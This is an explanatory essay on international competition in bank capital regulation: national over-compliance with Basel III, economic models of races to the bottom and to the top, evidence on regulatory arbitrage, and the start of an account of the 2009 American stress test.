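The Swiss and Swedish rules look less strict when banks are judged by their leverage ratio, which is equity relative to total assets. Walter reproduces estimates of this ratio for big banks at the end of 2013 by Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the American deposit insurer. Nordea had 4.13% and UBS 3.31%, while the average for G-SIBs outside the United States was 4.07%. Nordea's published CET1 ratio that year was above 13%. The difference came from low risk weights, especially on mortgages. Stefan Ingves, the governor of the Riksbank, had called these low weights a cause for concern in 2011.

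In 2014, Swedish regulators raised the minimum risk weight on Swedish mortgages from 15% to 25%, according to Finansinspektionen's *Capital requirements for Swedish banks*. With a capital requirement of 12%, this increases the capital a bank must hold for every 1,000 kronor of mortgages from 18 kronor to 30. Euromoney's *Regulation* estimates that minimum capital requirements for the largest Swedish banks then ranged from 14.5% to over 19%.

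The American leverage rule is also somewhat less strict than it looks, because American accounting lets banks report smaller balance sheets than international standards do. By Hoenig's figures, Goldman Sachs's leverage ratio falls from 7.71% to 4.09% under international standards. In April 2014, American regulators proposed to address this by bringing their measure of exposures into line with Basel's.

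### How common over-compliance was

Walter calls this behaviour over-compliance, which he defines as national regulation stricter than the minimum international standard. He found that it was common well before the crisis. In 2010, 53 of the 132 countries in his data required more total capital than Basel's 8%. The proportion had been about 40% since 2001, and individual countries rarely switched between requiring more than 8% and not. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that competition pushes every country down to the minimum, but it also means that the crisis cannot explain most over-compliance.

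Most of the countries that exceeded the Basel minimum were poorer ones, where a high requirement may have little effect in practice. After the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998, Indonesian banks reported capital of around 20% of risk-weighted assets, against about 12% at American banks, but failed to report many of their bad loans. Walter calls a strict rule that does not constrain banks "mock compliance". Some poor countries also had good reason to be strict in practice, because their governments could not afford to rescue a failing bank. Rich countries' requirements had stayed closer to the minimum. Britain and the United States, which had done most to shape the original Basel standard, largely kept to the minimum until 2010. After that, Britain and, in some respects, the United States went beyond it.

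Some countries later relaxed or postponed their stricter rules. Singapore set a minimum capital ratio of 12% in 1992, all of it in Tier 1 capital. Its banks complained that this depressed their returns compared with foreign banks', and between 1998 and 2007 the regulator halved the Tier 1 requirement. Competition seems to have weakened the standard, though the banks' complaints alone do not prove it. In 2011 China announced slightly higher minimums than Basel's, with earlier deadlines, and then postponed them as its economy slowed. That delay seems to have had more to do with domestic growth than with competition.

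Walter argues that a government's choice depends mainly on domestic factors: how its banking industry is organised, how much a rescue would cost, and whether politicians can assemble a coalition against the large banks. He adds that governments that had wanted stricter rules than the Committee would agree to were more likely to go further on their own, and senior British officials had said openly that they wanted stricter rules.

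### The cost of rescuing large banks

The simplest explanation of the European cases is that their banks were too big for their taxpayers. UBS and Credit Suisse together had assets worth 4.5 times Swiss GDP. In a speech to Swedish bankers two weeks before the November announcement, Ingves (2011), in *Basel III*, put the assets of Sweden's banks at about 425% of GDP. He named Switzerland and Britain as the two European countries with larger banking sectors relative to their economies, and pointed out that both were already planning to exceed the minimum. (The comparison evidently left out small financial centres such as Luxembourg.)

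Ingves estimated that a financial crisis would cost Sweden around 2,000 billion kronor, based on a mainstream estimate of just over 60% of a year's GDP. A banking collapse in the early 1990s had brought Sweden three years of falling output, and losses on lending in the Baltic countries had threatened another crisis in 2008 and 2009. The Riksbank's *An economic analysis of the banks' capital ratios* weighed the long-run costs and benefits and put the appropriate capital ratio for the major banks between 10% and 17%.

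Large banks give a government a motive to be strict, but Walter points out that they also have more political influence, so size alone does not determine what the government will do. Size does not explain the United States at all, since its banking sector was much smaller relative to its economy. Martin Noréus, who ran bank supervision at Finansinspektionen, rejected the explanation even for Sweden. In Euromoney's *Housing dip could knock the Nordics*, he said that tough requirements had been easier to impose because Swedish banks were exceptionally profitable, though he also pointed to rapid credit growth. The two accounts are compatible, because size may explain why the authorities wanted high requirements, while profits may explain why the banks could not easily refuse them.

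### Public anger

Voters' anger at bailouts probably explains which banks the rules targeted better than it explains how strict the rules were. Few voters demand a higher CET1 ratio, and Switzerland, where citizens can force a referendum, held none on bank capital in the years after the UBS rescue. In March 2013, 68% of Swiss voters supported giving shareholders more say over executives' pay, but that November voters rejected capping executives' pay at 12 times a company's lowest salary. Swedish banks' loan losses after 2008 were comparatively small, which gave voters less reason to be angry, but Sweden still set the highest common equity target of the four.

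Anger at large banks mattered more in the United States, where it had organised support. Thousands of small banks stood to gain from rules that applied only to the largest, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, made it risky for Republicans to side with Wall Street. JPMorgan's large trading loss in 2012 also weakened the argument that the best-run banks could manage their own risks. But the coalition's influence was limited, and a bill by Senators Sherrod Brown and David Vitter to require leverage ratios of 8% to 15% at large banks never got out of committee, despite the small banks' support.

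### Whether safer banks paid less to borrow

A race to the top requires a gain from being stricter than a rival, and none of the explanations so far involves one. The gain usually suggested is cheaper funding.

Sweden offers the best evidence that stricter rules can benefit a country. *Swedish Banks Get No Mercy as EU Agenda Ignored* (Levring and Carlstrom, 2013) reported that Swedish banks had some of the lowest funding costs in Europe. Insuring Handelsbanken's debt against default cost about 0.6% of the insured amount per year, the same as for the government of Japan and 0.17 percentage points less than for JPMorgan. Adair Turner, the British regulator, said in Stockholm that countries with their own stricter rules would "get advantages from it in the longer term". In *Banks in Capital Race to Top as Sweden's 12% Rule Sets Pace* (Bloomberg, February 2013), Christian Clausen, who ran Nordea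 and was president of the European Banking Federation, said that all banks would have to move to fairly high capital levels.

But the Swedish rule may not have caused the low funding costs. All four banks had more than 12% by early 2013, almost two years before the rule required it, and investors were already rewarding them for it. Clausen himself said that the market was demanding more capital. Swedish banks were also very profitable, and the Swedish state had little debt. The low debt mattered because, as Ingves had explained, investors lent cheaply to major banks that they assumed the state would rescue. When Denmark made senior creditors share the losses of a failed bank, Amagerbanken, the rating agency Moody's downgraded several other Danish banks. Some of the Swedish banks' funding advantage may therefore have come from Sweden's public finances rather than the banks' capital.

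A bank with more capital may also pay less for its debt without lowering its overall funding costs, because it uses more equity, and shareholders usually want a higher return than creditors do. In theory the two effects could cancel out, because more equity makes both the shares and the debt safer, so both groups should accept lower returns. Rochet surveyed eight studies of what happens in practice. They estimated that each extra percentage point of capital raises interest rates on loans by between 0.025 and about 0.15 percentage points, though most of the high estimates assume that investors do not respond to the greater safety at all. On those figures, the five points between Basel's 7% and Sweden's 12% would raise loan rates by between 0.125 and about 0.75 percentage points. That suggests extra capital raised costs on balance, though perhaps only slightly.

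The Swedish Bankers' Association, the banks' own lobby, took a similar view. Its *Real-economy cost of regulation in the Swedish Banking System* accepts that funding costs had historically fallen as capital requirements rose, but argues that this benefit shrinks as banks hold more capital. If so, a race to raise requirements driven by funding costs would stop by itself at some level, which might be well below what is best for society.

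Strict capital rules may help private banks compete, since wealthy clients choose a bank partly for its safety. Philipp Hildebrand, the head of the Swiss National Bank, said the 2010 proposals would make the Swiss financial centre more competitive, and Basel Committee assessors later found the Swiss industry broadly content with its strict regime. Small Swiss banks held much more capital than the rules required. Walter is unconvinced because the industry showed no enthusiasm for a higher leverage ratio, which would have signalled safety more convincingly.

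### Nordea's threat to leave

Competition for banks' headquarters created pressure for lower capital requirements. In April 2011 Björn Wahlroos, Nordea's chairman, suggested that the bank might leave Sweden to escape its capital rules. Ingves replied, in an interview quoted in *What It Takes to Be Toughest Bank Regulator* (2011), that a "race to the bottom" on capital was not in society's interest, and the authorities announced the 12% target seven months later. Nordea was the biggest bank in the region, but its threat to leave did not change the government's position, at least for a while.

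Nordea eventually moved its headquarters to Helsinki. It began planning the move in February 2017, after the government said it would raise bank fees, and its shareholders approved it in March 2018 with 96.9% in favour, according to Radio Canada International's *It's official* (2018). Nordea said it wanted a level playing field with its European peers, which Finland could offer as a member of the euro area's banking union.

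Nordea's move to Finland shows that exit threats are sometimes real, but it is poor evidence that high capital requirements drive banks out. Nordea had stayed in Sweden for more than six years after the 12% announcement, and the immediate trigger for leaving was a fee. It also said it would not change its capital policy after the move, although some analysts had expected it to hold less capital and pay out more. Amwal Al Ghad's *Banking group Nordea snubs Sweden with moving HQ to Finland* describes the Swedish requirements as a "stamp of quality" that had lowered borrowing costs. If investors valued the capital itself, Nordea could keep their approval without the Swedish rule, which weakens the case that a government gains much by being strict.

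### Did other countries follow?

A race also needs governments that respond to one another. Patrick Raaflaub, the head of the Swiss supervisor, said in 2010 that he was confident other countries would follow Switzerland. The Swiss Bankers Association was less confident and called on the authorities to make sure that international bodies adopted equally strict measures, but neither statement is evidence that any country followed.

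In August 2013 the Danish business minister, Henrik Sass Larsen, told Bloomberg that Denmark could not wait for southern Europe before regulating its own large banks (*Europe's Single Bank Rule Book Falls Apart as North Races Ahead*, 2013). "We must signal we are in control of things", he said, to strengthen the confidence of markets and customers. This is close to the motive a race to the top requires, although Denmark also had its own past bank failures to worry about.

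Sweden helped protect Norway's stricter mortgage rules from being undercut, rather than competing with them. When Norway tightened its risk weights on mortgages, Sweden's regulator, Finansinspektionen, introduced a 25% floor for Norwegian mortgages held by Swedish banks. This is an example of reciprocity, in which a country's requirement applies to all lending there, including by foreign banks. Without it, Swedish banks could have needed less capital than Norwegian banks for the same loan in Oslo, and they would have gained business from Norway's stricter rule.

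The clearest case of strict countries getting the rest to raise their standards came in January 2016, when the Basel Committee's oversight body confirmed the general leverage minimum of 3% and discussed an additional requirement for G-SIBs. By then, Business Recorder noted, the United States, Switzerland and Britain expected leverage ratios of 4% to 6% from their biggest banks. In *Basel Move Makes the Case for 'Gold-Plating' Capital Standards*, Heltman took the decision as support for the argument that exceeding an international standard can persuade others to raise it. Karen Petrou, an adviser on financial regulation, told Heltman that the United States had been a very important voice but had allies in Britain, Sweden and Switzerland, and might have struggled without them.

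The final agreement of December 2017 set the extra leverage requirement at half of each bank's G-SIB surcharge. A bank with a surcharge of 2% thus needed 4% in all, still less than the American 5%. Countries that wanted lower requirements had won something in 2016 too, in Petrou's view, when the oversight body sent back a plan to limit how far banks' own models could reduce their capital. (The 2017 agreement did include such a limit.)

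The countries that moved early seem to have influenced the outcome. They showed that a higher ratio was workable, and because their own banks already bore the cost, they had a reason to want foreign banks to bear it too. But other governments agreed to the higher ratio in negotiations, and there is little sign that their banks had been losing business to safer American or Swiss rivals, as they would have been in a race to the top. The episode is more like 1987, when the United States and Britain agreed on a standard first and then got other countries to adopt it, although this time the threat of shutting foreign banks out of New York and London played no visible part.

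### German and French resistance

Germany and France tried throughout the negotiations to weaken Basel III, which suggests that strictness did not bring a clear advantage. Howarth and Quaglia interviewed regulators and bankers and reviewed more than a hundred responses to the Basel Committee's consultations. They found that British and American regulators wanted a high capital requirement, a narrow definition of capital and a leverage ratio, and that the British wanted all of it in force by 2015. French and German regulators opposed a binding leverage ratio, and Germany wanted about a decade to adjust. In September 2010 German regulators refused to endorse the Committee's draft until it was changed.

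Howarth and Quaglia attribute this to two features of each country's banking system. The first was how much capital the banks already had. Germany's public-sector banks could not simply issue shares, so they relied on "silent participations", which combine features of debt and equity. Most of these would no longer count as high-quality capital under Basel III, and the German banking associations asked for a grace period of at least 30 years. French banks counted their insurance subsidiaries' capital as their own, although the insurers needed it to cover insurance losses. The International Monetary Fund estimated that French banks would lose 28.9% of their Tier 1 capital if they could no longer count it.

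The second feature was how much companies depended on bank loans. German firms, especially small ones, relied on long relationships with their banks, and regulators feared that banks would meet a higher ratio by lending less. British regulators had less reason to worry about either feature. Their banks had raised capital in 2008 and 2009, partly from the government, and one senior banker told Howarth and Quaglia that British banks "could live with" the new levels. A tougher minimum would help British banks against most European competitors, though the industry worried about American and Chinese banks, whose governments might not apply it.

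Competition therefore shaped both sides' positions through how much capital their banks already had. Swedish banks were close to 12% when Sweden announced its target, and British banks were close to the Basel level when Britain argued for it. Governments were most willing to demand capital from banks that already had it or could easily earn it. This is another reason to be careful with the Swedish evidence, because the banks' strength may have made the strict rules possible more than it resulted from them.

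The same disagreements returned when the EU turned Basel III into law. The European Commission wanted uniform rules, while Sweden and Britain insisted on the right to exceed them. Anders Borg, the Swedish finance minister, warned in GlobalCapital's *Swedish Minister Backs Stricter E.U. Bank Regs* that there would be no deal otherwise. The law adopted in June 2013 gave both countries room to add their own buffers. It also let banks keep counting their insurance subsidiaries' capital, as France had wanted, and did not yet make the leverage ratio binding. In December 2014 the Basel Committee's assessors rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the agreement, but the EU kept the insurance exception.

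## Models of when competition lowers or raises standards

Economic models of regulatory competition show what one government gains or loses when another changes its rules, though few can explain why countries went beyond Basel III. Depending on what a model includes, governments that act separately set capital requirements too low or too high for their joint good. The standard account of the race to the bottom is Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (2006), which developed the argument of their 2001 working paper.

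### Why separate regulators end up too lax

In their model, banks from two countries compete for borrowers in both, and each bank follows its home country's capital rules wherever it lends. Each country's regulator values both stability and its own banks' profits. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges*, suggests that profits might count either because the industry has captured the regulator or because the regulator takes account of everyone with a stake in the banks. A higher requirement makes banks safer but less profitable, so even a regulator with no foreign rivals would stop raising it at some point.

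Foreign competition gives regulators more reason to loosen capital requirements. Bahaj and Malherbe (2023), in *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, explain that a country that lowers its requirement makes its own banks' funding cheaper, so they take business from foreign rivals at home and abroad. The regulator counts that business as a gain and ignores the other country's loss. It also ignores the benefit that safer banks bring to their partners abroad. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Michael Barr warned that lower capital standards in several jurisdictions could threaten American stability.

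A made-up formula, much simpler than the published model, shows how these effects add up. Let *a* and *b* be the capital requirements of countries A and B, in percent, and suppose A's regulator scores each outcome as

9*a* + *b* − ½*a*² − 3(*a* − *b*)

Here 9*a* is stability at home, and *b* is the stability A gains when B's banks are safer. The squared term is the burden on A's banks, which grows faster as the requirement rises. The last term is the business A's banks lose when A is stricter than B. B's regulator uses the same formula with the letters swapped.

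When A's regulator raises its requirement slightly, A's score gains 9 per point for stability but loses *a* for burden and 3 for lost business. The regulator therefore stops at 6%, where the losses equal the gain, and B's regulator does the same. A single regulator for both countries would count the benefit to the neighbour and ignore the lost business, which only moves from one country to the other, so it would choose 10%. Each country scores 50 if both are at 10% and 42 if both are at 6%. But if A drops to 6% while B stays at 10%, A scores 58 and B scores 34.

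Those four outcomes can be turned into a simple game. The payoffs in this illustration are smaller numbers in the same order, with A's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A is lax | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If regulator B is strict, regulator A gets 5 by being lax and 4 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 3 by being lax and 1 by being strict. A is better off lax either way, and so is B, so both end up with 3 although both would prefer 4. This can happen even if neither regulator is careless or thinks that low standards are good. An agreement to be strict would help them both, but each would then be tempted to break it.

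"Race" is a loose word for this, because the model compares the standards regulators choose separately with those they would choose together, and includes little about how they reach them. (In the formula above, A chooses 6% whatever B does.) Dell'Ariccia makes the same qualification, and defines the race to the bottom more precisely as standards laxer than they would be if both agencies took full account of their effects across the border.

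Standards can also be too lax when regulators move in opposite directions. Kara (2013), in *Essays on International Financial Regulation*, models banks in two countries that must sell assets in a crisis to the same group of outside investors. The more they sell, the lower the price, and a low price hurts the banks of both countries. If one regulator limits borrowing more tightly, its banks sell less in a crisis and the price holds up better. That makes borrowing less dangerous for the other country's banks, so the other regulator loosens its rules. Both regulators still set weaker rules than a joint regulator would, even though neither loosens its rules to match the other. Kara's model leaves out competition for borrowers, so the result does not depend on it.

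### When countries accept a common regulator

A common regulator would account for the cross-border effects, but it would probably have to apply one rule to countries with different needs. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that countries are more likely to accept a common regulator if their needs are similar and their financial systems are closely connected. They also find that all the countries will prefer one only if its standard is higher than any of them would set alone.

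This requirement follows from the position of the laxer country, which could already have matched its stricter neighbour and chose not to. Making it match the neighbour therefore leaves it worse off, and it gains only if the neighbour becomes stricter as well. Suppose, in the formula above, that B cares slightly more about stability (10*b* instead of 9*b*) and would choose 7% on its own. A, the laxer country, scores 46 if each country sets its own standard, 45.5 if both have to be at 7%, and 50 if both are at 10%. B also gains at 10%, so the two can agree on that standard.

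If B cares much more about stability (13*b*) and would choose 10% on its own, A would lose from any common requirement. A scores 58 at 6%, while its banks win business from B's, and would score at most 50 under a common requirement. B would have to offer A something else in return for agreeing to one.

Adding a third country makes agreement harder. If countries A and B form a union and raise their standards, their banks lose business to banks from country C. C now has safer neighbours without tightening its own standards, so it has less reason to join. Dell'Ariccia therefore doubts that a partial union will naturally grow into a wider one. The model still fits the euro area's banking union, whose members are closely integrated and have fairly similar financial systems.

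Basel I grew out of a deal between two countries, but countries in the model join a union only if they prefer membership to being left alone. In 1987, Japan also had to consider the risk of losing business in London and New York.

### When a common standard does harm

Viral Acharya's *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (2003) models how countries with the same capital requirement can still compete through their treatment of failing banks. If one government rescues banks more readily, its banks can take more risk at the same capital ratio. They expand and reduce the profits of banks in the stricter country, whose government then comes under pressure to be more lenient too. This can draw countries towards the most lenient rescue policy. Acharya proposes requiring more capital where the government is readier to rescue banks, which means giving up the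 uniform standard.

This objection differs from Romano's, which was that a mistake in a shared rule spreads to everyone who follows it. It also matters when comparing national requirements, because a country with a generous rescue policy may need a higher ratio to be as safe as its neighbours.

Morrison and White (2009), in *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, assume that some regulators are better than others at telling sound banks from unsound ones. A less skilled regulator can compensate by requiring banks to hold more capital. A more skilled one can therefore set a lower requirement without being lax, so ranking countries by their published capital ratios can mislead.

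Skilled regulators also attract the best banks, leaving the other country with a smaller and weaker banking sector. Morrison and White call this cherry-picking. A common standard prevents it, but only by holding every country to rules that suit the weakest regulator, which shrinks the banking sector in the country that regulates well. If the regulators are similarly skilled, this loss is small and a common standard is better for the countries taken together, but if their skill differs greatly, it is better to let each set its own rules and accept some cherry-picking. When banks can get licences in several countries, cherry-picking matters only for local banks that fail to get a second licence, so a common standard has less benefit.

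Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, Kara, and Morrison and White all conclude, for different reasons, that common rules work best between similar countries. The Basel Committee agrees a minimum and lets members exceed it, which avoids some of the drawbacks of uniform rules. This does not help a country that has unusually good supervisors and therefore wants to go below the minimum.

### How strict standards can overshoot

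In 2016 Haufler and Maier set out to explain post-crisis over-compliance by changing two of the earlier models' assumptions. Banks in their model differ in quality, and governments care about taxpayers and consumers as well as bank profits.

A bank's quality is the probability that the business it lends to will succeed, which depends on how well the bank monitors and supports that business. If the business fails, so does the bank, and taxpayers repay the depositors. A low-quality bank benefits most from insured deposits because it often doesn't have to repay them.

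To see how a capital requirement drives out weak banks, suppose a loan of 1 pays back 1.5 if the business succeeds and nothing if it fails. Depositors want their money back without interest, while owners need 1.2 for each 1 they put in. With a capital requirement of 10%, the bank has 0.6 left after repaying depositors if the loan succeeds, and its capital costs 0.12 either way. It breaks even if the chance of success is 20%. With a requirement of 20%, it has 0.7 left and its capital costs 0.24, so it needs a chance of 34%. Banks between 20% and 34% leave the market. (The example holds the loan rate fixed. The probabilities are so low because the model includes banks of every quality, down to those whose loans always fail.)

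Borrowers in the model cannot judge an individual bank, but they know its country and how strict that country is. A business loses its setup costs if it fails, so it will pay more for a loan from a country whose banks are better on average. A stricter capital requirement raises costs for a country's banks, since capital is more expensive than deposits, but it also lets the remaining banks charge more. When requirements are very low, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the stricter country's banks can gain both profits and market share. This could explain why large, productive banks sometimes support tighter rules.

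As the requirement rises, the remaining banks become more alike and there is less to gain from removing the worst. Haufler and Maier prove that governments nevertheless keep raising it past the point where a stricter requirement attracts business. At the level each country chooses, a further increase would reduce its banks' lending and move some of it abroad. The government accepts this because its taxpayers would have fewer failed banks to pay for.

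The move raises bank profits in the neighbouring country, because its banks face less competition. Its consumers lose, because businesses in both countries sell in the same market and tighter credit means they produce less. Its taxpayers also lose, because its banks lend more and some weaker banks that could not survive before become profitable. If governments give equal weight to all three groups, the losses exceed the gain. Each country ignores the net loss it imposes on the other, so both end up with higher requirements than they would have chosen together.

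The result depends heavily on those weights. If governments cared only about bank profits, only the first effect would remain, so stricter rules in one country would benefit its neighbour and requirements would again be too low. Haufler and Maier's model therefore contains the older result as a special case. Which assumption is more realistic depends partly on politics. Admati and Hellwig (2011), in *Global "Level-Playing-Field" Arguments are Invalid*, rejected the idea that a country should weaken its rules to help its banks compete, while bankers on both sides of the Atlantic were lobbying for such changes. The lobbying suggests that governments do listen to arguments about bank profits.

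Haufler and Maier also worked out examples in which the two countries differ. In one, country 1 comes to care twice as much about taxpayers' losses as country 2 does, perhaps because country 1's banking sector is large relative to its economy.

| | Both care equally | Country 1 cares twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement, country 1 | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Capital requirement, country 2 | 33.5% | 33.7% |
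| Taxpayers' expected losses, country 1 | 0.325 | 0.172 |
| Taxpayers' expected losses, country 2 | 0.325 | 0.342 |
| Bank profits, country 1 | 1.068 | 0.957 |
| Bank profits, country 2 | 1.068 | 1.159 |

(The requirements are far above any real ones and should not be taken as estimates.)

In this example, country 1's taxpayers save 0.153 and country 2's lose an extra 0.017, so only about a ninth of the saving is shifted abroad and the rest is a true reduction. Country 2 also hardly changes its own requirement. If governments in the 2010s were competing in this way, we would expect them to respond little to one another. The scarcity of such responses after Basel III is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of race than against a race to win customers by being safe. A better test would be whether risk moved to countries with weaker rules.

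A second game, again only an illustration, captures the overshooting. It has the same payoffs as the first with the labels swapped.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| A is lax | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each country is now better off strict, whatever the other does. A country that is lax alone gets only 1, because it ends up with the other's weak banks and risky loans. Both countries therefore choose to be strict and get 3 each, though they would prefer to be lax together and get 4 each. To reach that outcome, they would need to agree on a maximum requirement rather than a minimum. The European Commission wanted such a maximum in 2011, partly because it thought stricter rules in one member state might shift risks to another.

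A race to the top can raise standards past the right level, because nothing in either game makes the countries stop there. People who cite such a race as reassuring tend to overlook this. In banking, overshooting would mean that households and firms pay more for credit than the extra safety is worth. How much that matters depends on how costly capital is. If Admati and her colleagues are right that it costs society little, standards can rise a long way before overshooting does much harm.

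### How far to trust the overshooting result

Haufler and Maier assume that a bank failure causes losses only in the bank's own country. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez assume that trouble at banks spreads across borders, as does Kara, and in their models a stricter country makes its neighbours safer. Adding that benefit to Haufler and Maier's model would offset some or all of the harm to foreign taxpayers. After 2008 it is hard to defend leaving that benefit out, at least for the largest banks, which were the main targets of the stricter national rules.

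The model also depends on borrowers noticing how strict a bank's home country is and paying more for the safety. Sinn (2003) assumed instead, in an early model of regulatory competition, that a bank's customers cannot tell good regulation from bad. A country that regulates well then bears the cost without its banks earning a premium, much as a seller of sound used cars cannot get a good price from buyers who suspect that any car may be faulty. The result is a race to the bottom. Haufler and Maier suggest testing their assumption by checking whether banks from stricter countries charge more for similar loans, but leave this to later research. Overshooting could still occur without the premium, since shifting risk to foreign taxpayers does not require it, but banks would no longer gain from strict rules.

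They cite as motivation the success of Swiss banks, whose share of bank credit in 22 European countries rose from less than 4% in 2008 to 6.5% in 2015, while the share of German banks fell. *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards* (Houben 2020), a summary of the published article for investment professionals, repeats the comparison. The comparison is weak evidence because the Swiss franc rose by nearly half against the euro over those years, which by itself would turn a share of 4% into almost 6%. The Swiss banks' share also began to rise two years before Switzerland announced its stricter rules, which were aimed at only two banks.

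### Reciprocity and the countercyclical buffer

In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, a country gains by undercutting other countries' capital requirements because its banks follow their home requirement wherever they lend. Basel III removed this feature from one part of the requirement, the countercyclical buffer, which countries can add during a credit boom and release in a downturn. Reciprocity is compulsory for this buffer, so every bank's home regulator must enforce the rate set by the borrower's country, up to the agreed maximum.

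Suppose country A sets a buffer of 2% and country B sets none. A bank from A and a bank from B each have risk-weighted loans of 1,000 in A and 3,000 in B. Without reciprocity, A's bank would need extra capital of 80 (2% of all its loans) and B's bank would need none. With reciprocity, each needs 20, because only the loans in A count. If A now cuts its buffer to zero, lending in A becomes cheaper for both banks and A's bank gains no advantage in B, so undercutting no longer wins any market share.

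Even with reciprocity, regulators may not choose the right capital requirement. Bahaj and Malherbe argue that countries then compete for banks' capital instead of for borrowers. Banks have limited capital and put it where it earns the highest return. A higher requirement can attract that capital, because banks that have to lend less can charge more for loans, much as a monopolist can earn more by selling less.

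A made-up example shows both possibilities. Suppose a country's banks have 10 units of capital in total and pay 4% on deposits, and the interest rate on loans rises as lending falls.

| Capital requirement | Total lending | Loan rate | Interest earned | Interest paid | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 5% | 10 | 7.6 | 24% |
| 10% | 100 | 7% | 7 | 3.6 | 34% |
| 20% | 50 | 8% | 4 | 1.6 | 24% |

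The returns are high because the example leaves out loan losses and running costs. Going from 5% to 10% raises the return, so capital flows in from abroad until returns are equal again. Going from 10% to 20% lowers the return, and capital flows out. Each regulator is tempted to stop too soon when an increase drives capital away, and to go too far when an increase attracts capital, because the extra capital makes its own financial system safer and the other country's less safe.

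Bahaj and Malherbe expect the first case in normal times, because banks usually respond to higher requirements partly by raising more capital, which in their model happens only if capital is flowing in. They expect the reverse in a crisis, when capital is scarce. Competing regulators would therefore raise the buffer too much in good times and cut it too much in bad times. Requirements are also more likely to be too low if bank failures are especially costly, if banks are strongly tempted to gamble, or if borrowers cut back sharply when loans become more expensive.

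Bahaj and Malherbe derive this result from a model with two identical countries and offer it as a prediction rather than a finding about any actual buffer. Reciprocity also covers only some of the rules. Some other requirements, such as those on particular kinds of loans, apply to foreign banks only if their home regulator volunteers to enforce them, as Sweden did for Norwegian mortgages.

### Whether banks respond to differences in rules

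Nearly all of these arguments depend on business moving when countries' rules differ. There is good evidence that it does, but less evidence on how much of it moves.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma studied bank lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They used surveys of regulators to measure how strict each country's rules were, and found that banks sent more money to countries with fewer rules than their home country. They worried that this could lead to a destructive race to the bottom. But the effect was considerably stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so lax rules alone did not attract large sums. Surveys can measure written rules more easily than enforcement, and countries with different rules also differ in many other ways that matter to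 banks.

Temesvary (2023) found a similar pattern among American banks, which were more likely to enter foreign markets with laxer capital and disclosure requirements. In countries with more powerful and independent regulators, they lent less through local subsidiaries and more directly from the United States. A regulator that counted only the foreign banks on its territory would therefore overestimate how much lending its strictness had driven away.

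Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell studied whether regulation at home affects how banks lend abroad in *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), which covers 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks that faced higher minimum capital requirements and tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad, especially if their home supervisors were less effective. Local rules and economic conditions are unlikely to explain the difference, because banks from several home countries were lending in the same places. Home countries may still differ in other ways, such as how much competition their banks face at home.

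This is the closest any of the studies comes to showing that strict rules push risk onto other countries. It supports Haufler and Maier only in part, as they acknowledge. In their model, lending moves because one country's banking sector shrinks and another's grows, not because a single bank behaves differently in two places. The difference affects who bears the losses. A bank that lends through a foreign branch usually relies on deposit insurance at home, so some of the risk it takes abroad would fall on the strict country's own taxpayers.

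Evidence from bank takeovers is more favourable. Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada, in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (2015), examined 916 cross-border deals and 7,297 domestic ones announced between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than their targets' countries, which fits the idea that banks go abroad to escape regulation. But the combined share prices of buyer and target rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, which Karolyi and Taboada think is more consistent with harmless arbitrage than with destructive arbitrage. A well-run bank from a strict country may improve the bank it buys. Share prices are not conclusive evidence of this, because shareholders would also gain if the deal let the bank take more risk at taxpayers' expense.

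The most useful evidence on the size of the effect comes from Britain, where supervisors had long set different capital requirements for different banks. Foreign banks' British branches were exempt because they answered to their home regulators. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that banks lent less when their requirements rose, and that the exempt branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction. Undercutting can clearly win business, but about two-thirds of a stricter rule's effect remained even without reciprocity from foreign regulators. The data predate the crisis, when requirements were lower and London was unusually open to foreign banks, so the proportion could differ elsewhere.

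All of these studies are about banks. A race also requires governments to change their rules in response to what banks do, or what they expect banks to do, and there is less evidence of that. Kara compared capital rules across countries and over time to find what made some stricter than others. The clearest result was that countries where investment earned high returns had less strict rules, as Kara's model predicts, because they lose more by giving up lending. There was also some evidence of weaker rules where the state owned more of the banks, and less certain evidence of the same where a few banks dominated the market. These are mostly domestic reasons for lax rules, and any of them could apply to a country without a foreign rival.

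## How stress tests spread, and why the United States opened its models

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital it would have left. Before 2009 banks mostly ran such tests for their own use. Within a few years supervisors in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were running them too, even though a bad result can force a bank to raise capital or cut its dividend. Their spread involved a good deal of international coordination, and some of the tests were not demanding, although some writers on AI cite them as a demanding standard that spread without such coordination and without countries undercutting one another.

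### The American test of 2009

In late February 2009 American supervisors began a simultaneous review of the country's 19 largest banks, which Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, called unprecedented. They wrote a scenario in which unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, while house prices fell by 22% in the first year and 7% in the second. They then estimated each bank's losses, starting from the bank's own projections and correcting those that looked too optimistic. From these losses, the bank's expected earnings and its existing reserves, they worked out how much capital it would have at the end of 2010. A bank had to raise more capital if its projected common equity was below 4% of risk-weighted assets, or its projected Tier 1 capital below 6%.

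The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gave the results on 7 May.

| All 19 banks | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Losses in 2009 and 2010 | 600 |
| Earnings and reserves available to absorb them | 363 |
| Extra capital needed by ten of the banks, counted from the end of 2008 | 185 |
| Amount already raised or arranged by May 2009 | 110 |
| Amount still to raise | 75 |

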